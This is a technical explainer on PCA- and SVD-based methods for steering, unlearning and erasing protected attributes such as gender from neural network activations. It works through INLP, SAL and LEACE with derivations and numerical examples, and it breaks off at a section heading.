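# Spectral SVD and PCA methods for editing information in neural network representations

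## What do PCA and SVD compute, and what is being edited?

Spectral editing methods change the information that a neural network's internal vectors carry. Each method builds a matrix of variances or covariances from those vectors, splits it into directions by principal component analysis (PCA) or the singular value decomposition (SVD), and then keeps, shrinks or deletes some of the directions. The word "spectral" comes from the spectrum of a matrix, the set of its eigenvalues or singular values. PCA goes back to papers by Karl Pearson in 1901 and Harold Hotelling in 1933. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, mention that Elman applied it in 1991 to the hidden states of a simple recurrent network, to trace how they moved as the network processed a sentence word by word. Elman used PCA only to observe the network, while spectral editing also writes the result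 back into it.

Researchers edit representations for three purposes. Steering changes a model's behaviour at run time, for instance towards honesty or away from toxic language. Attribute removal hides a protected property, such as gender or race, from predictors that take the network's vectors as input. Unlearning removes something from a trained model. *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (2026) traces the term from one meaning, removing the influence of particular training examples on a classifier, to another, removing a whole concept from a generative model, where the concept is spread over many prompts and parameters.

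### Activations and directions

When a language model processes text, every layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. That vector is the activation, or representation. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the activation after layer $\ell$ is a running total:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

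The attention module (Attn) brings in information from other tokens, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately, and $h'_\ell$ is the total after attention adds its output. People call this running total the residual stream. Since layers add to it, a vector an engineer adds at one layer stays in the sum that later layers take as input.

The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status, as Barez and colleagues point out, so a concept such as "gender" may lie along any direction, and there is no reason to expect it to align with a single coordinate. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction $\phi$, the product $\phi^\top h$ roughly measures how strongly the concept is present in $h$, and adding or subtracting $\phi$ changes the model's behaviour accordingly. Steering and linear erasure both rely on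 this hypothesis.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). The strong version has known counterexamples, such as the circle on which some language models place the days of the week. A circle lies in a plane, so removing it means deleting a two-dimensional subspace rather than a single line. This is one reason to speak of small subspaces as well as directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that directions can drift from layer to layer and that different concepts' directions are rarely exactly orthogonal.

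Results also depend on how the concept is defined. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes (linear classifiers that take activations as input) on a network that had learned the board game Othello. According to Lee and colleagues, the probes reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy at telling black pieces from white, but 99 per cent at telling the current player's pieces from the opponent's. Even a perfect probe would show only that information can be read from the activations, not that later layers use it, so an edit can hide the information without changing the network's behaviour.

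### Three matrices

Let $x$ be an activation with $d$ coordinates and mean $\mu$. Its covariance matrix is

$$C = \mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)(x-\mu)^\top].$$

Entry $(i,j)$ of the covariance matrix $C$ measures how coordinates $i$ and $j$ vary together, and the diagonal holds the variances. *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD* (Feucht, 2026) gives the example that if one coordinate stood for gender and another for income, their covariance would probably be large. The variance along any unit vector $a$ is $a^\top C a$. In practice, researchers estimate $C$ by averaging over a sample of activations.

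If one skips the subtraction of the mean, the result is the uncentred second moment,

$$M = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top] = C + \mu\mu^\top.$$

Without centring, the mean counts as variation, so a long mean vector can dominate the leading direction. The distinction is easy to lose because some fields reserve the name "SVD" for the uncentred calculation, as Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) complain in *Principal component analysis*. They also report that many eigenvectors of the centred and uncentred matrices are often similar.

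Neither matrix involves a label. For that one needs the cross-covariance matrix between the activations and a label vector $z$ with mean $\nu$:

$$A = \mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)(z-\nu)^\top].$$

Entry $(i,j)$ of $A$ is the covariance between coordinate $i$ of the activation $x$ and coordinate $j$ of the label $z$. For any vectors $a$ and $b$, the product $a^\top A b$ is the covariance between $a^\top x$ and $b^\top z$.

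A small example makes the difference concrete. Let the label $z$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance. Activations have two coordinates, with mean $(1,0)$ in the positive class and $(-1,0)$ in the negative class, and both classes have the same covariance around their means:

$$C_{\text{within}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&9\end{pmatrix}.$$

The total covariance adds the spread of the class means to the spread within classes. The overall mean is zero, so $C$ and $M$ coincide:

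$$C = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&9\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&9\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[xz] = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

With this coding of the label, $A$ is half the difference between the class means. The second coordinate varies a lot and has the same mean in both classes.

### Eigenvectors and singular vectors

PCA looks for the unit vector $a$ along which the variance $a^\top C a$ is greatest. Jolliffe and Cadima derive the answer with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which enforces the unit length. Differentiating $a^\top C a - \lambda(a^\top a - 1)$ with respect to $a$ and setting the result to zero gives

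$$Ca = \lambda a.$$

A vector that satisfies this is an eigenvector of $C$, meaning that multiplying it by $C$ scales it without changing its direction. The scaling factor is the eigenvalue $\lambda$, which equals the variance along $a$, so the top principal component is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Each later component maximises variance among directions orthogonal to all the earlier ones. A component's share of the total variance is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. People commonly keep enough components to account for 70 per cent of the variance, a cut-off that Jolliffe and Cadima call subjective.

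If $a$ solves the equation then so does $-a$, so PCA does not determine the sign of any component. This hardly matters for deletion, but steering requires another way to choose the sign, because PCA does not distinguish the "more honest" direction from the "less honest" one.

The SVD applies to any matrix $Y$, square or not, and writes it as a weighted sum of paired directions:

$$Y = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

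The left singular vectors $u_i$ are orthonormal, as are the right singular vectors $v_i$, and the singular values $s_i$ are non-negative. $Y$ maps each $v_i$ to $u_i$ scaled by $s_i$. PCA is the special case where the rows of $Y$ are $n$ centred activations. The right singular vectors are then the principal components, with variances $s_i^2/(n-1)$.

*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) applies the same decomposition to the cross-covariance matrix $A$. The first pair of singular vectors $(u_1, v_1)$ maximises the covariance between $u_1^\top x$ and $v_1^\top z$ over all unit vectors. The left singular vectors therefore rank directions in activation space by how much activations along them covary with the label. The number of useful directions is at most the number of coordinates in the label. In the example, the only useful direction is $(1,0)$.

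One can also take the SVD of a weight matrix. Feucht warns against assuming that this is closely related to PCA on activations, because the weights determine how a layer stretches any input, while activation covariances depend on which inputs the model received.

### Deleting a direction

An orthogonal projection deletes a unit vector $u$ by subtracting each point's component along it:

$$P = I - uu^\top.$$

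Each point moves perpendicularly onto what remains, which is also the shortest possible move. An oblique projection deletes the same $u$ by

$$P = I - uw^\top, \qquad w^\top u = 1.$$

An oblique projection also moves points along $u$, but $w^\top x$ determines how far, where $w$ is a different direction from $u$. Choosing $w$ separately lets an edit account for correlations between coordinates and keep information that an orthogonal projection would destroy. Both kinds of projection satisfy $P^2 = P$, so applying one a second time changes nothing, but only an orthogonal projection has a symmetric matrix.

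What a projection deletes is its null space, the set of vectors that it sends to zero:

$$\mathrm{null}(P) = \{v : Pv = 0\}.$$

Adding a matrix $D$ to a layer's weights leaves the layer's output unchanged for every input in the null space of $D$. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts, starts from the fact that the activation edit $x \mapsto Px + b$ changes the cross-covariance between the activations and the label from $A$ to $PA$. The edit therefore removes all covariance with the label exactly when the columns of $A$ lie in the null space of $P$.

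Whitening is the remaining tool. A whitening matrix $W$ rescales the data so that every direction has variance one and no two coordinates covary:

$$WCW^\top = I.$$

This equation has infinitely many solutions, because rotating whitened data leaves it white. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, compare the usual choices. PCA whitening rotates the data onto the principal components and divides each by its standard deviation. ZCA whitening, $W = C^{-1/2}$, then rotates back to the original axes, and they prove that it changes the data least, in mean squared distance, of any whitening. When there are fewer activations than coordinates, as can easily happen in a model with thousands of coordinates, $C$ has zero eigenvalues and no inverse, so one has to use a pseudoinverse that ignores the directions with zero variance.

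### Why variance is a poor guide to a label

In the running example, the eigenvalues of $C$ are $(11 \pm \sqrt{65})/2$, or about 9.53 and 1.47. The top principal component is about $(0.26, 0.97)$ and accounts for 87 per cent of the variance. It points almost entirely along the second coordinate, which has the same average in both classes.

Suppose that someone deletes it with an orthogonal projection, hoping to remove the label. The cross-covariance changes from $(1,0)$ to

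$$PA \approx (0.93,\,-0.25),$$

which has a length of about 0.97. So 97 per cent of the length survives. If each class follows a Gaussian distribution, the best linear classifier was right 91.0 per cent of the time before the deletion and is right 90.7 per cent of the time after it. A classifier that uses only the deleted component manages about 53 per cent, barely better than a coin.

The numbers in this example were chosen to make PCA fail, but the failure is general because PCA has no access to $z$ and nothing in its objective favours directions that differ between the classes. The result also depends on units. Dividing the second coordinate by ten moves the top component to about $(0.99, 0.10)$, close to the label direction, although a linear classifier can predict the label exactly as well as before. PCA can work well when the label dominates the variance. With class means at $(5,0)$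 and $(-5,0)$, deleting the top component would leave only about 12 per cent of the cross-covariance's length. Anyone who uses PCA to find a concept must either assume that the concept dominates the variance or arrange the data so that it does.

In trained networks, the variance a feature explains is not a reliable measure of its importance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to classify two features of its input, one an easy linear function and the other a hard nonlinear one. The network learned both well enough to classify unseen examples perfectly, and it used the same kind of linear readout for each. In the layer just before that readout, the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one around 5 per cent. The top principal components separated the inputs cleanly by the easy feature and showed no clear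 trace of the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, so variance in a representation partly reflects the order in which the network learned its features.

The SVD of the cross-covariance avoids this problem, but it needs labels and detects only differences in means. If two classes have the same mean and differ only in spread, $A$ is zero and the method removes nothing, even though a curved boundary could separate many of the examples.

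### The common recipe

Spectral editing methods differ in many details, but most of them follow four steps.

1. Choose the matrix. This fixes what counts as a strong direction: variation in general for $C$, variation with a label for $A$.
2. Decompose it by PCA or SVD into directions, each with an eigenvalue or singular value.
3. Choose a spectral filter, which is a rule $f$ that gives each direction a weight. A weight of one keeps the direction, zero deletes it, and anything in between damps it.
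4. Apply the filter to activations or to weights.

For orthonormal directions $u_i$ with eigenvalues or singular values $\lambda_i$, steps three and four amount to

$$x \mapsto \mu + E(x-\mu), \qquad E = \sum_i f(\lambda_i)\, u_i u_i^\top.$$

A filter whose weights are all 0 or 1 gives an orthogonal projection. Whitening the data first and undoing the whitening afterwards generally makes the projection oblique. Weights can also be negative. *MidSteer* (2026), a paper on steering generative models, describes a reflection that gives the component along a concept's direction a weight of $-1$, which swaps the concept for its opposite. Plain steering adds a fixed vector to every activation, so it is a shift rather than a filter, though the vector may come from PCA or SVD.

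The choice in step four is mostly practical. An edit to activations happens while the model runs, and switching it off restores the original model. An edit to weights permanently changes the model's parameters. A linear filter $E$ on a layer's output can become a weight edit. If the layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $B$, replacing $B$ with $EB$ gives the same output as multiplying $Bx$ by $E$.

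## How do spectral methods remove a protected attribute?

Researchers first removed gender from word vectors with PCA, then with a series of trained classifiers, and later with the SVD of a cross-covariance matrix. The results below date from 2016 to 2023. A later method, LEACE, has replaced all three as the standard linear baseline. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, describes it as the state of the art, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) uses it as its main eraser. Papers such as *C²U in RAG* (2026) still include the classifier method as a comparison.

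### PCA on pairs of words

A word embedding gives each word one vector, whatever the context. Simple arithmetic on these vectors can solve analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) found that the same arithmetic produces the analogy in its title, using a 300-dimensional embedding built from Google News articles.

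To find a gender direction, they took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and subtracted each pair's own mean from its two words. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the vectors of pair $i$, this leaves plus and minus half their difference, so the matrix for PCA is

$$C_{\text{pairs}} = \tfrac14 \sum_{i=1}^{10} (a_i-b_i)(a_i-b_i)^\top.$$

Subtracting one word's vector from the other's removes what the two words share before PCA begins. For example, "daughter" and "son" both refer to someone's child, and the subtraction removes that shared meaning. Taking differences is a way to make a concept dominate the variance. It worked fairly well here. The top component explained most of the variance among the ten differences, whereas the eigenvalues of ten random vectors decline gradually.

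Bolukbasi and colleagues then edited the embedding in two steps. The first, "neutralise", deletes the gender direction from words that should be neutral, such as "babysit", and rescales them to unit length. The second, "equalise", adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word is equally far from both. Ten crowd workers judged each of the embedding's top 150 he–she analogies. A majority saw a gender stereotype in 19 per cent of them before the edit and 6 per cent after it. Accuracy on a standard analogy test stayed at 57.0 per cent.

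Gender information can remain even when an embedding produces fewer stereotyped analogies. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) cite Gonen and Goldberg (2019), who found that methods of this kind mostly hide the bias. They also tested GloVe, another word embedding. After they deleted all ten pair differences, a linear classifier could still tell male-associated from female-associated words 80.7 per cent of the time.

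### Deleting what a classifier uses

Ravfogel and colleagues proposed learning the directions from labelled data. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict the guarded attribute, the property that the edit should hide. It then removes the direction of the classifier's weight vector with an orthogonal projection. INLP repeats both steps on the projected data until a new classifier does no better than guessing the most common class. On GloVe, 35 rounds reduced accuracy from 100 per cent to 49.3 per cent, and ten rounds reduced it to 54.4 per cent.

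One round is not enough because the best linear classifier's direction can differ from the direction that separates the class means. In the running example, the two classes differ on average only in the first coordinate, but the best linear classifier uses a direction proportional to $(9,-2)$. It does so because the second coordinate correlates with the first within each class, so subtracting some of it cancels noise. Deleting $(9,-2)$ changes the cross-covariance from $(1,0)$ to about $(0.05, 0.21)$, which is 22 per cent of its original length, and a new classifier can still be right 52.8 per cent of the time. Deleting $(1,0)$ instead would have left nothing for a linear classifier to use.

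Each round of INLP on a two-class attribute removes one dimension, and the method can take many rounds. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers to remove gender from biographies encoded by BERT, a language model whose standard version has 768-dimensional activations. Many of these rounds may be unnecessary, since *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection based on class means removes the protected attribute from GloVe vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP.

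### SAL step by step

Shao and colleagues' spectral attribute removal (SAL) replaces the series of classifiers with one SVD. It takes $n$ activations $x^{(i)}$, each paired with a vector $z^{(i)}$ that encodes its guarded attribute.

1. Estimate the cross-covariance matrix from the data:

$$\Omega = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x^{(i)} (z^{(i)})^\top.$$

2. Compute the SVD of $\Omega$, which gives the left singular vectors $u_1, u_2, \dots$, strongest first.

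3. Choose how many to delete. The rule sets a threshold $\alpha \ge 1$ and takes the smallest $k$ for which $\sigma_1/\sigma_{k+1} > \alpha$, where $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th singular value. Deletion therefore stops once the next direction is weak compared with the first. Shao and colleagues add that $k$ never needs to exceed the rank of $\Omega$, which is the number of non-zero singular values.

4. Delete the top $k$ directions:

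$$x \mapsto \Big(I - \sum_{i=1}^k u_iu_i^\top\Big)x.$$

SAL removes the strongest directions found by the SVD and keeps the rest, whereas SVD is usually used to keep the strongest. The University of Edinburgh's project page, *Erasure of Information from Neural Representations*, describes this as flipping the SVD "on its head". If the means are zero, deleting every direction with a non-zero singular value makes the cross-covariance zero, and *LEACE* proves that zero cross-covariance is enough to prevent linear prediction of the attribute.

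The edited vectors have as many coordinates as before, so an existing classifier can take them as input, but Shao and colleagues found that it often performs badly without retraining. INLP has the same problem. They tried a compromise that mixes the projection with the identity matrix, in proportions $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. This gives a graded spectral filter in which the top $k$ directions have a weight of $1-\lambda$ and all others keep a weight of one. On a set of biographies, a larger $\lambda$ made both gender and profession harder to predict with the original classifiers. Above $\lambda = 0.4$, accuracy fell much more sharply with INLP than with SAL.

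### How well SAL worked

Shao and colleagues first tested SAL on GloVe vectors for the 150,000 most common words. They ranked the words along the he–she direction and labelled the top 7,500 male and the bottom 7,500 female. A linear classifier predicted these labels perfectly. Deleting one direction with SAL left its accuracy unchanged, and deleting two reduced it to 50.2 per cent. Similarities between the vectors matched human ratings slightly better after the deletion, with the correlation on the SimLex-999 test rising from 0.371 to 0.391. However, nonlinear classifiers could still predict gender after SAL had deleted 30 directions.

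This is an easy test because the labels come from a direction in the embedding itself. A later paper by the same researchers calls the dataset "trivial to debias" and reports that k-means, a clustering algorithm with no access to the labels, splits these words into the two gender groups without error.

The second test is closer to a real application. It classifies the sentiment of tweets by speakers of African American English and Standard American English as positive or negative, with each author's neighbourhood as a proxy for race. DeepMoji, a network trained to predict emojis, turns the tweets into vectors, and a classifier predicts sentiment from the vectors. The experimenters varied how strongly race and sentiment were correlated. At a ratio of 0.8, speakers of African American English wrote 80 per cent of the positive tweets and 20 per cent of the negative ones, so race was a strong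 cue that the classifier could use to predict sentiment.

They measured unfairness by the TPR gap. For a given true class, this is the difference between the two groups in the share of that class's members that the classifier identifies correctly. Shao and colleagues report these results:

| Ratio | Accuracy, unedited | Accuracy, INLP | Accuracy, SAL ($k=2$) | Gap, unedited | Gap, INLP | Gap, SAL ($k=1$) | Gap, SAL ($k=2$) |
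|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.765 | 0.763 | 0.767 | 0.146 | 0.120 | 0.145 | 0.110 |
| 0.6 | 0.753 | 0.757 | 0.753 | 0.226 | 0.191 | 0.228 | 0.090 |
| 0.7 | 0.741 | 0.748 | 0.736 | 0.319 | 0.263 | 0.316 | 0.116 |
| 0.8 | 0.720 | 0.529 | 0.719 | 0.404 | 0.011 | 0.365 | 0.186 |

Deleting two directions with SAL reduced accuracy very little at any ratio and cut the gap by more than half at the three higher ratios. INLP had by far the smallest gap at 0.8, but its classifier was close to guessing at that ratio, which narrows the gap because guessing treats both groups alike.

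INLP's collapse in the last row may be partly due to the experimental set-up. In the INLP paper, at the same ratio, accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.67 and the gap from 0.45 to 0.15. That is a large loss of accuracy, but the result is still well above chance. The unedited classifiers also differ. As the ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.8, their accuracy climbs from 0.76 to 0.84 in the INLP paper but drops from 0.765 to 0.720 in the SAL paper, possibly because the INLP test set had the same imbalance as the training data and the SAL test set did not. Whatever the reason, the two papers' numbers are not directly comparable.

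SAL's advantage was clearer with few race labels. Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with labels for only 5,000 of the 100,000 training tweets. At the 0.8 ratio, SAL with $k=2$ kept an accuracy of 0.711 and a gap of 0.175, nearly the same as with all the labels. INLP's accuracy fell below 0.6 at every ratio, even at 0.5, where it had not reduced accuracy when all the labels were available. A plausible explanation is that INLP keeps training classifiers until none succeeds, so it deletes many directions that reflect noise in a small sample, while SAL deletes only two directions.

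The third test predicts which of 28 professions a person has from a short biography, with gender as the guarded attribute. Here the gap is the root mean square over all professions. With BERT activations, SAL at $k=2$ reduced the gap from 0.214 to 0.096 and accuracy from 0.80 to 0.786. INLP reduced the gap further, to 0.065, but accuracy fell to 0.693, so the choice between them depends on how much accuracy one will give up for a smaller gap.

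A later experiment only partly reproduced the BERT result. In *Erasure of Unaligned Attributes from Neural Representations*, Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2023) fitted SAL to 30,000 biographies with their true gender labels, and the gap fell only from 0.20 to 0.18, close to the 0.178 that the first paper reported for $k=1$. With FastText, a simpler encoder based on word vectors, both papers report a gap of 0.12 after SAL.

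### Nonlinear features and unpaired labels

Kernel SAL (kSAL) applies the same idea to nonlinear features of the activations. Let the columns of $\Phi$ hold the features of the $n$ activations, and the columns of $\Psi$ those of their labels. The matrix to decompose is $\Omega = \Phi\Psi^\top$, which can be enormous or even infinite. A kernel is a function that gives the inner product of two examples' features without computing the features, so kSAL can work with the $n \times n$ matrices $K_\phi = \Phi^\top\Phi$ and $K_\psi = \Psi^\top\Psi$. If $w$ is an eigenvector of $K_\psi K_\phi$ with a non-zero eigenvalue, then $\Phi w$ is an eigenvector of $\Omega\Omega^\top$, so it points along a left singular vector of $\Omega$. On GloVe, deleting two such directions reduced gender accuracy to 44.5 per cent with a polynomial kernel and 50.2 per cent with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which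 compares examples by distance. Results on the other tasks were mixed. For BERT biographies, the polynomial kernel cut the gap from 0.335 to 0.251, but with the RBF kernel the gap rose from 0.239 to 0.311. The $n \times n$ matrices limit the method to modest datasets. Shao and colleagues used 15,000 training examples, which took about five hours on one processor.

Sensitive labels often exist only as totals for a population. For this case, the 2023 paper introduces assignment-maximisation SAL (AMSAL), which estimates which label belongs to which activation. It starts from a random assignment and alternates two steps. It first computes the SVD of $\Omega$ under the current assignment, then projects activations and labels onto the singular vectors and reassigns the labels to maximise the total inner product, while keeping each label's frequency near its known share. After at most a hundred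 iterations, SAL deletes the directions found. On BERT biographies AMSAL assigned gender correctly 85 per cent of the time, while k-means reached 100 per cent. AMSAL failed on tweets where race and sentiment were both split evenly. The assignments matched sentiment about 75 per cent of the time and race less than 60 per cent, so the edit removed the wrong attribute. Sentiment accuracy fell from 0.77 to 0.52 and the racial gap grew from 0.14 to 0.17. Shao and colleagues recommend comparing the assignments with the task labels to check for this problem before applying the edit.

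### Why did SAL need two directions?

In the GloVe experiment, deleting one direction did nothing and deleting two removed everything. This is odd for an attribute with two classes. Suppose that a share $p$ of the activations belongs to the first class, with mean $m_1$, and a share $q = 1-p$ to the second, with mean $m_2$. Let the label be one-hot, meaning $(1,0)$ for the first class and $(0,1)$ for the second. The properly centred cross-covariance is

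$$A = \big(\,p(m_1-\mu),\;\; q(m_2-\mu)\,\big) = pq\,(m_1-m_2)\,(1,\,-1).$$

Both columns of $A$ are multiples of $m_1-m_2$, so $A$ has rank 1. Deleting that direction makes $A$ zero, and accuracy should have fallen to chance at $k=1$.

The formula for $\Omega$ in step 1, however, subtracts no means. The SAL paper assumes "without loss of generality" that they are zero. If they are not, and nobody subtracts them, the matrix is

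$$\Omega = \big(\,p\,m_1,\;\; q\,m_2\,\big).$$

Its columns span both class means, so its rank is normally 2. For classes of equal size, write $m_1 = \mu+\delta$ and $m_2 = \mu-\delta$, where $\mu$ is the overall mean and $\delta$ is half the difference between the classes. Then

$$\Omega\Omega^\top = \tfrac12\left(\mu\mu^\top + \delta\delta^\top\right).$$

When $\mu$ and $\delta$ are orthogonal, the left singular vectors point along them, with singular values $\|\mu\|/\sqrt2$ and $\|\delta\|/\sqrt2$. If the overall mean $\mu$ is longer than $\delta$, its direction comes first. SAL with $k=1$ then removes a direction along which the classes have the same average, and removing the difference between the class means requires $k=2$.

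The running example reproduces the GloVe pattern if we add a third coordinate that has mean 5 in both classes and is independent of the other two. The class means become $(1,0,5)$ and $(-1,0,5)$, and the singular values of the uncentred $\Omega$ are about 3.54, for the third coordinate, and 0.71, for the first. Deleting one direction removes the third coordinate and leaves the best linear classifier's accuracy at 91.0 per cent. Deleting two also removes the first coordinate, and accuracy drops to 50 per cent. With centring, only the first coordinate would need to be deleted.

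This explanation holds only if the labels were one-hot and neither the activations nor the labels were centred. Centring either one would turn $\Omega$ into $A$. In the SAL paper, however, the GloVe labels are $+1$ and $-1$. With that coding and classes of equal size, $\Omega$ would be the single column $\delta$, and removing one direction would again have been enough. One direction was not enough, so the experiment may have used a two-column coding that the paper does not describe.

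The AMSAL paper indirectly supports this explanation. It sets the number of deleted directions equal to the rank of $\Omega$, and gives this number as "between 2 to 6" across all experiments. A centred matrix for two genders would have rank 1, which is below that range. One experiment combines three age groups with two genders, making six categories. A centred one-hot matrix for six categories has rank 5 at most, while an uncentred one can have rank 6. The tweet results are also consistent with the explanation, since deleting one direction hardly changed the gap at the three lower ratios. The explanation remains an inference, though, because neither paper states outright that the means were not subtracted or that the two-class gender labels were one-hot.

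If this is right, omitting the centring makes SAL delete one more direction than it needs to, along with any useful information in that direction. Omitting it can also make the rule for choosing $k$ stop too early. In the three-coordinate example, the first singular value is five times the second, so any threshold $\alpha$ below 5 gives $k=1$. SAL then deletes only the irrelevant coordinate, and the label remains as easy to predict as before.

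## What is the smallest edit that removes all linear information?

SAL needs a rule for how many directions to delete, and INLP keeps deleting directions until a newly trained classifier fails. *LEACE* (Belrose et al.) gives an exact condition for when activations contain nothing that a linear predictor can use. It then derives least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), the edit that meets this condition with the least change to the activations.

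### When does a linear predictor have nothing to use?

Let $z$ be a one-hot label, and let every class have non-zero probability. A linear predictor computes $\eta(x) = Gx + c$, and a loss $L(\eta, z)$ measures how bad that output is when the label is $z$. The theorem covers every loss that is convex in the prediction, meaning the loss of an average prediction is never higher than the average of the losses. The usual training losses for linear classifiers, such as cross-entropy and the hinge loss of support vector machines, are convex.

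Activations linearly guard the label if, for all of these losses, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, had already given a similar definition for cross-entropy. Belrose and colleagues prove that the following statements are equivalent:

1. The activations linearly guard the label.
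2. Every class has the same mean activation, $\mathbb{E}[x \mid z=j] = \mu$ for all $j$.
3. The cross-covariance matrix $A$ between activations and label is zero.

To get from equal means to guardedness, replace each activation by the mean of its class. Jensen's inequality, the general form of the convexity property above, guarantees that this cannot raise the expected loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(Gx+c,\,z)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_z\big[L(G\,\mathbb{E}[x\mid z]+c,\;z)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_z\big[L(G\mu+c,\;z)\big].$$

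The last step uses the assumption that all class means equal $\mu$. The predictor on the right outputs $G\mu+c$ for every example, so it is a constant guess. So for every linear predictor, some constant guess does at least as well.

The converse is easiest to see for logistic regression with two classes, coded 0 and 1. The best constant guess is the share $p$ of examples with $z=1$. Starting from that guess, with all weights at zero, the gradient of the expected loss with respect to the weights is

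$$\mathbb{E}[(p-z)\,x] = -\mathrm{Cov}(x,z).$$

If the covariance is not zero, a small step along it from the constant predictor lowers the loss, so guardedness requires zero covariance. Belrose and colleagues prove the same for any number of classes.

The link between means and covariances is a line of algebra. For coordinate $i$ of the activation and class $j$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, z_j) = \Pr(z_j=1)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[x_i\mid z_j=1]-\mu_i\big),$$

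which is zero exactly when the class mean equals the overall mean.

The theorem is about expected convex loss, so it does not cover accuracy. Suppose that a coordinate equals $-1$ for 90 per cent of the examples in one class and $9$ for the rest, and that the other class is the mirror image. Both means are zero, so logistic regression learns nothing from this coordinate. Yet a linear classifier that assigns negative values to the first class is right 90 per cent of the time. A few outliers can thus make the class means equal even when most examples differ between the classes. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* measures guarding by counting misclassifications and warns of this problem.

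Making the class means equal sometimes removes more than linear information. Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning*, point out that if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, they differ only in their means. Once a linear edit makes the means equal, the two distributions are identical and no classifier, even a nonlinear one, can separate them. Real activations may not meet these conditions, so nonlinear predictors may still succeed. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also notes that researchers have to estimate the means and covariances from a sample, and guardedness on that sample does not automatically carry over to new data.

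### Deriving the edit

Since an affine edit $x \mapsto Px+b$ turns $A$ into $PA$, it achieves linear guardedness exactly when $PA=0$. Many matrices satisfy this, including $P=0$, which deletes everything. Belrose and colleagues choose the one that minimises the mean squared change, $\mathbb{E}\|Px+b-x\|^2$.

Whitening the representation simplifies the problem. Let $y = W(x-\mu)$ with $W = C^{-1/2}$, so that the coordinates of $y$ are uncorrelated and each has variance one. The cross-covariance between $y$ and the label is $WA$. If $A$ has rank $r$, we can rotate $y$ so that its first $r$ coordinate axes span the column space of $WA$. Only these $r$ coordinates then covary with the label.

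Each coordinate of the original activation is a weighted sum of the whitened ones,

$$x_i - \mu_i = \sum_j c_{ij}\,y_j,$$

and the edited coordinate is another such sum, with weights $e_{ij}$. The condition $PA=0$ forces $e_{ij}=0$ for the first $r$ whitened coordinates and leaves the remaining weights free. Since the $y_j$ are uncorrelated with variance one, the mean squared change in coordinate $i$ is

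$$\sum_j (c_{ij}-e_{ij})^2.$$

This is smallest when every free weight keeps its old value. The best edit therefore deletes the $r$ whitened coordinates that covary with the label and leaves the others alone. Undoing the whitening gives the LEACE formula,

$$x \;\mapsto\; x - W^{-1}\,\Pi\,W\,(x-\mu),$$

where $\Pi$ is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of $WA$. If $C$ has no inverse, pseudoinverses take the place of $C^{-1/2}$ and $W^{-1}$. The argument treats each coordinate of $x$ separately, so the answer stays the same if some coordinates matter more than others. In fact, the same edit minimises the mean squared change for every norm that comes from an inner product.

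For a label with two values, $A$ is a single column $a$, and the formula simplifies to

$$x \;\mapsto\; x - a\,\frac{a^\top C^{-1}(x-\mu)}{a^\top C^{-1}a}.$$

Each point moves along $a$, the direction between the class means, by an amount that depends on $C^{-1}a$. For Gaussian classes with equal covariances, $C^{-1}a$ is the direction of the best linear classifier. LEACE thus uses the classifier's direction to calculate how much to subtract, whereas INLP deletes that direction.

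In the running example, $a=(1,0)$ and

$$C^{-1}=\frac{1}{14}\begin{pmatrix}9&-2\\-2&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad P_{\text{LEACE}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&2/9\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P_{\text{SAL}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

With centring, SAL deletes the first coordinate, so its mean squared change is that coordinate's variance, 2. LEACE replaces the first coordinate with $\tfrac29$ of the second. Its mean squared change is

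$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x_1-\tfrac29x_2)^2\big] = 2-\tfrac89+\tfrac49=\tfrac{14}{9}\approx1.56.$$

Both edits reduce the cross-covariance to exactly zero. One round of INLP makes a slightly smaller change to the activations (1.48) but leaves some cross-covariance. A second round would delete the only remaining dimension and bring the total change to 11.

### Why the best projection is oblique

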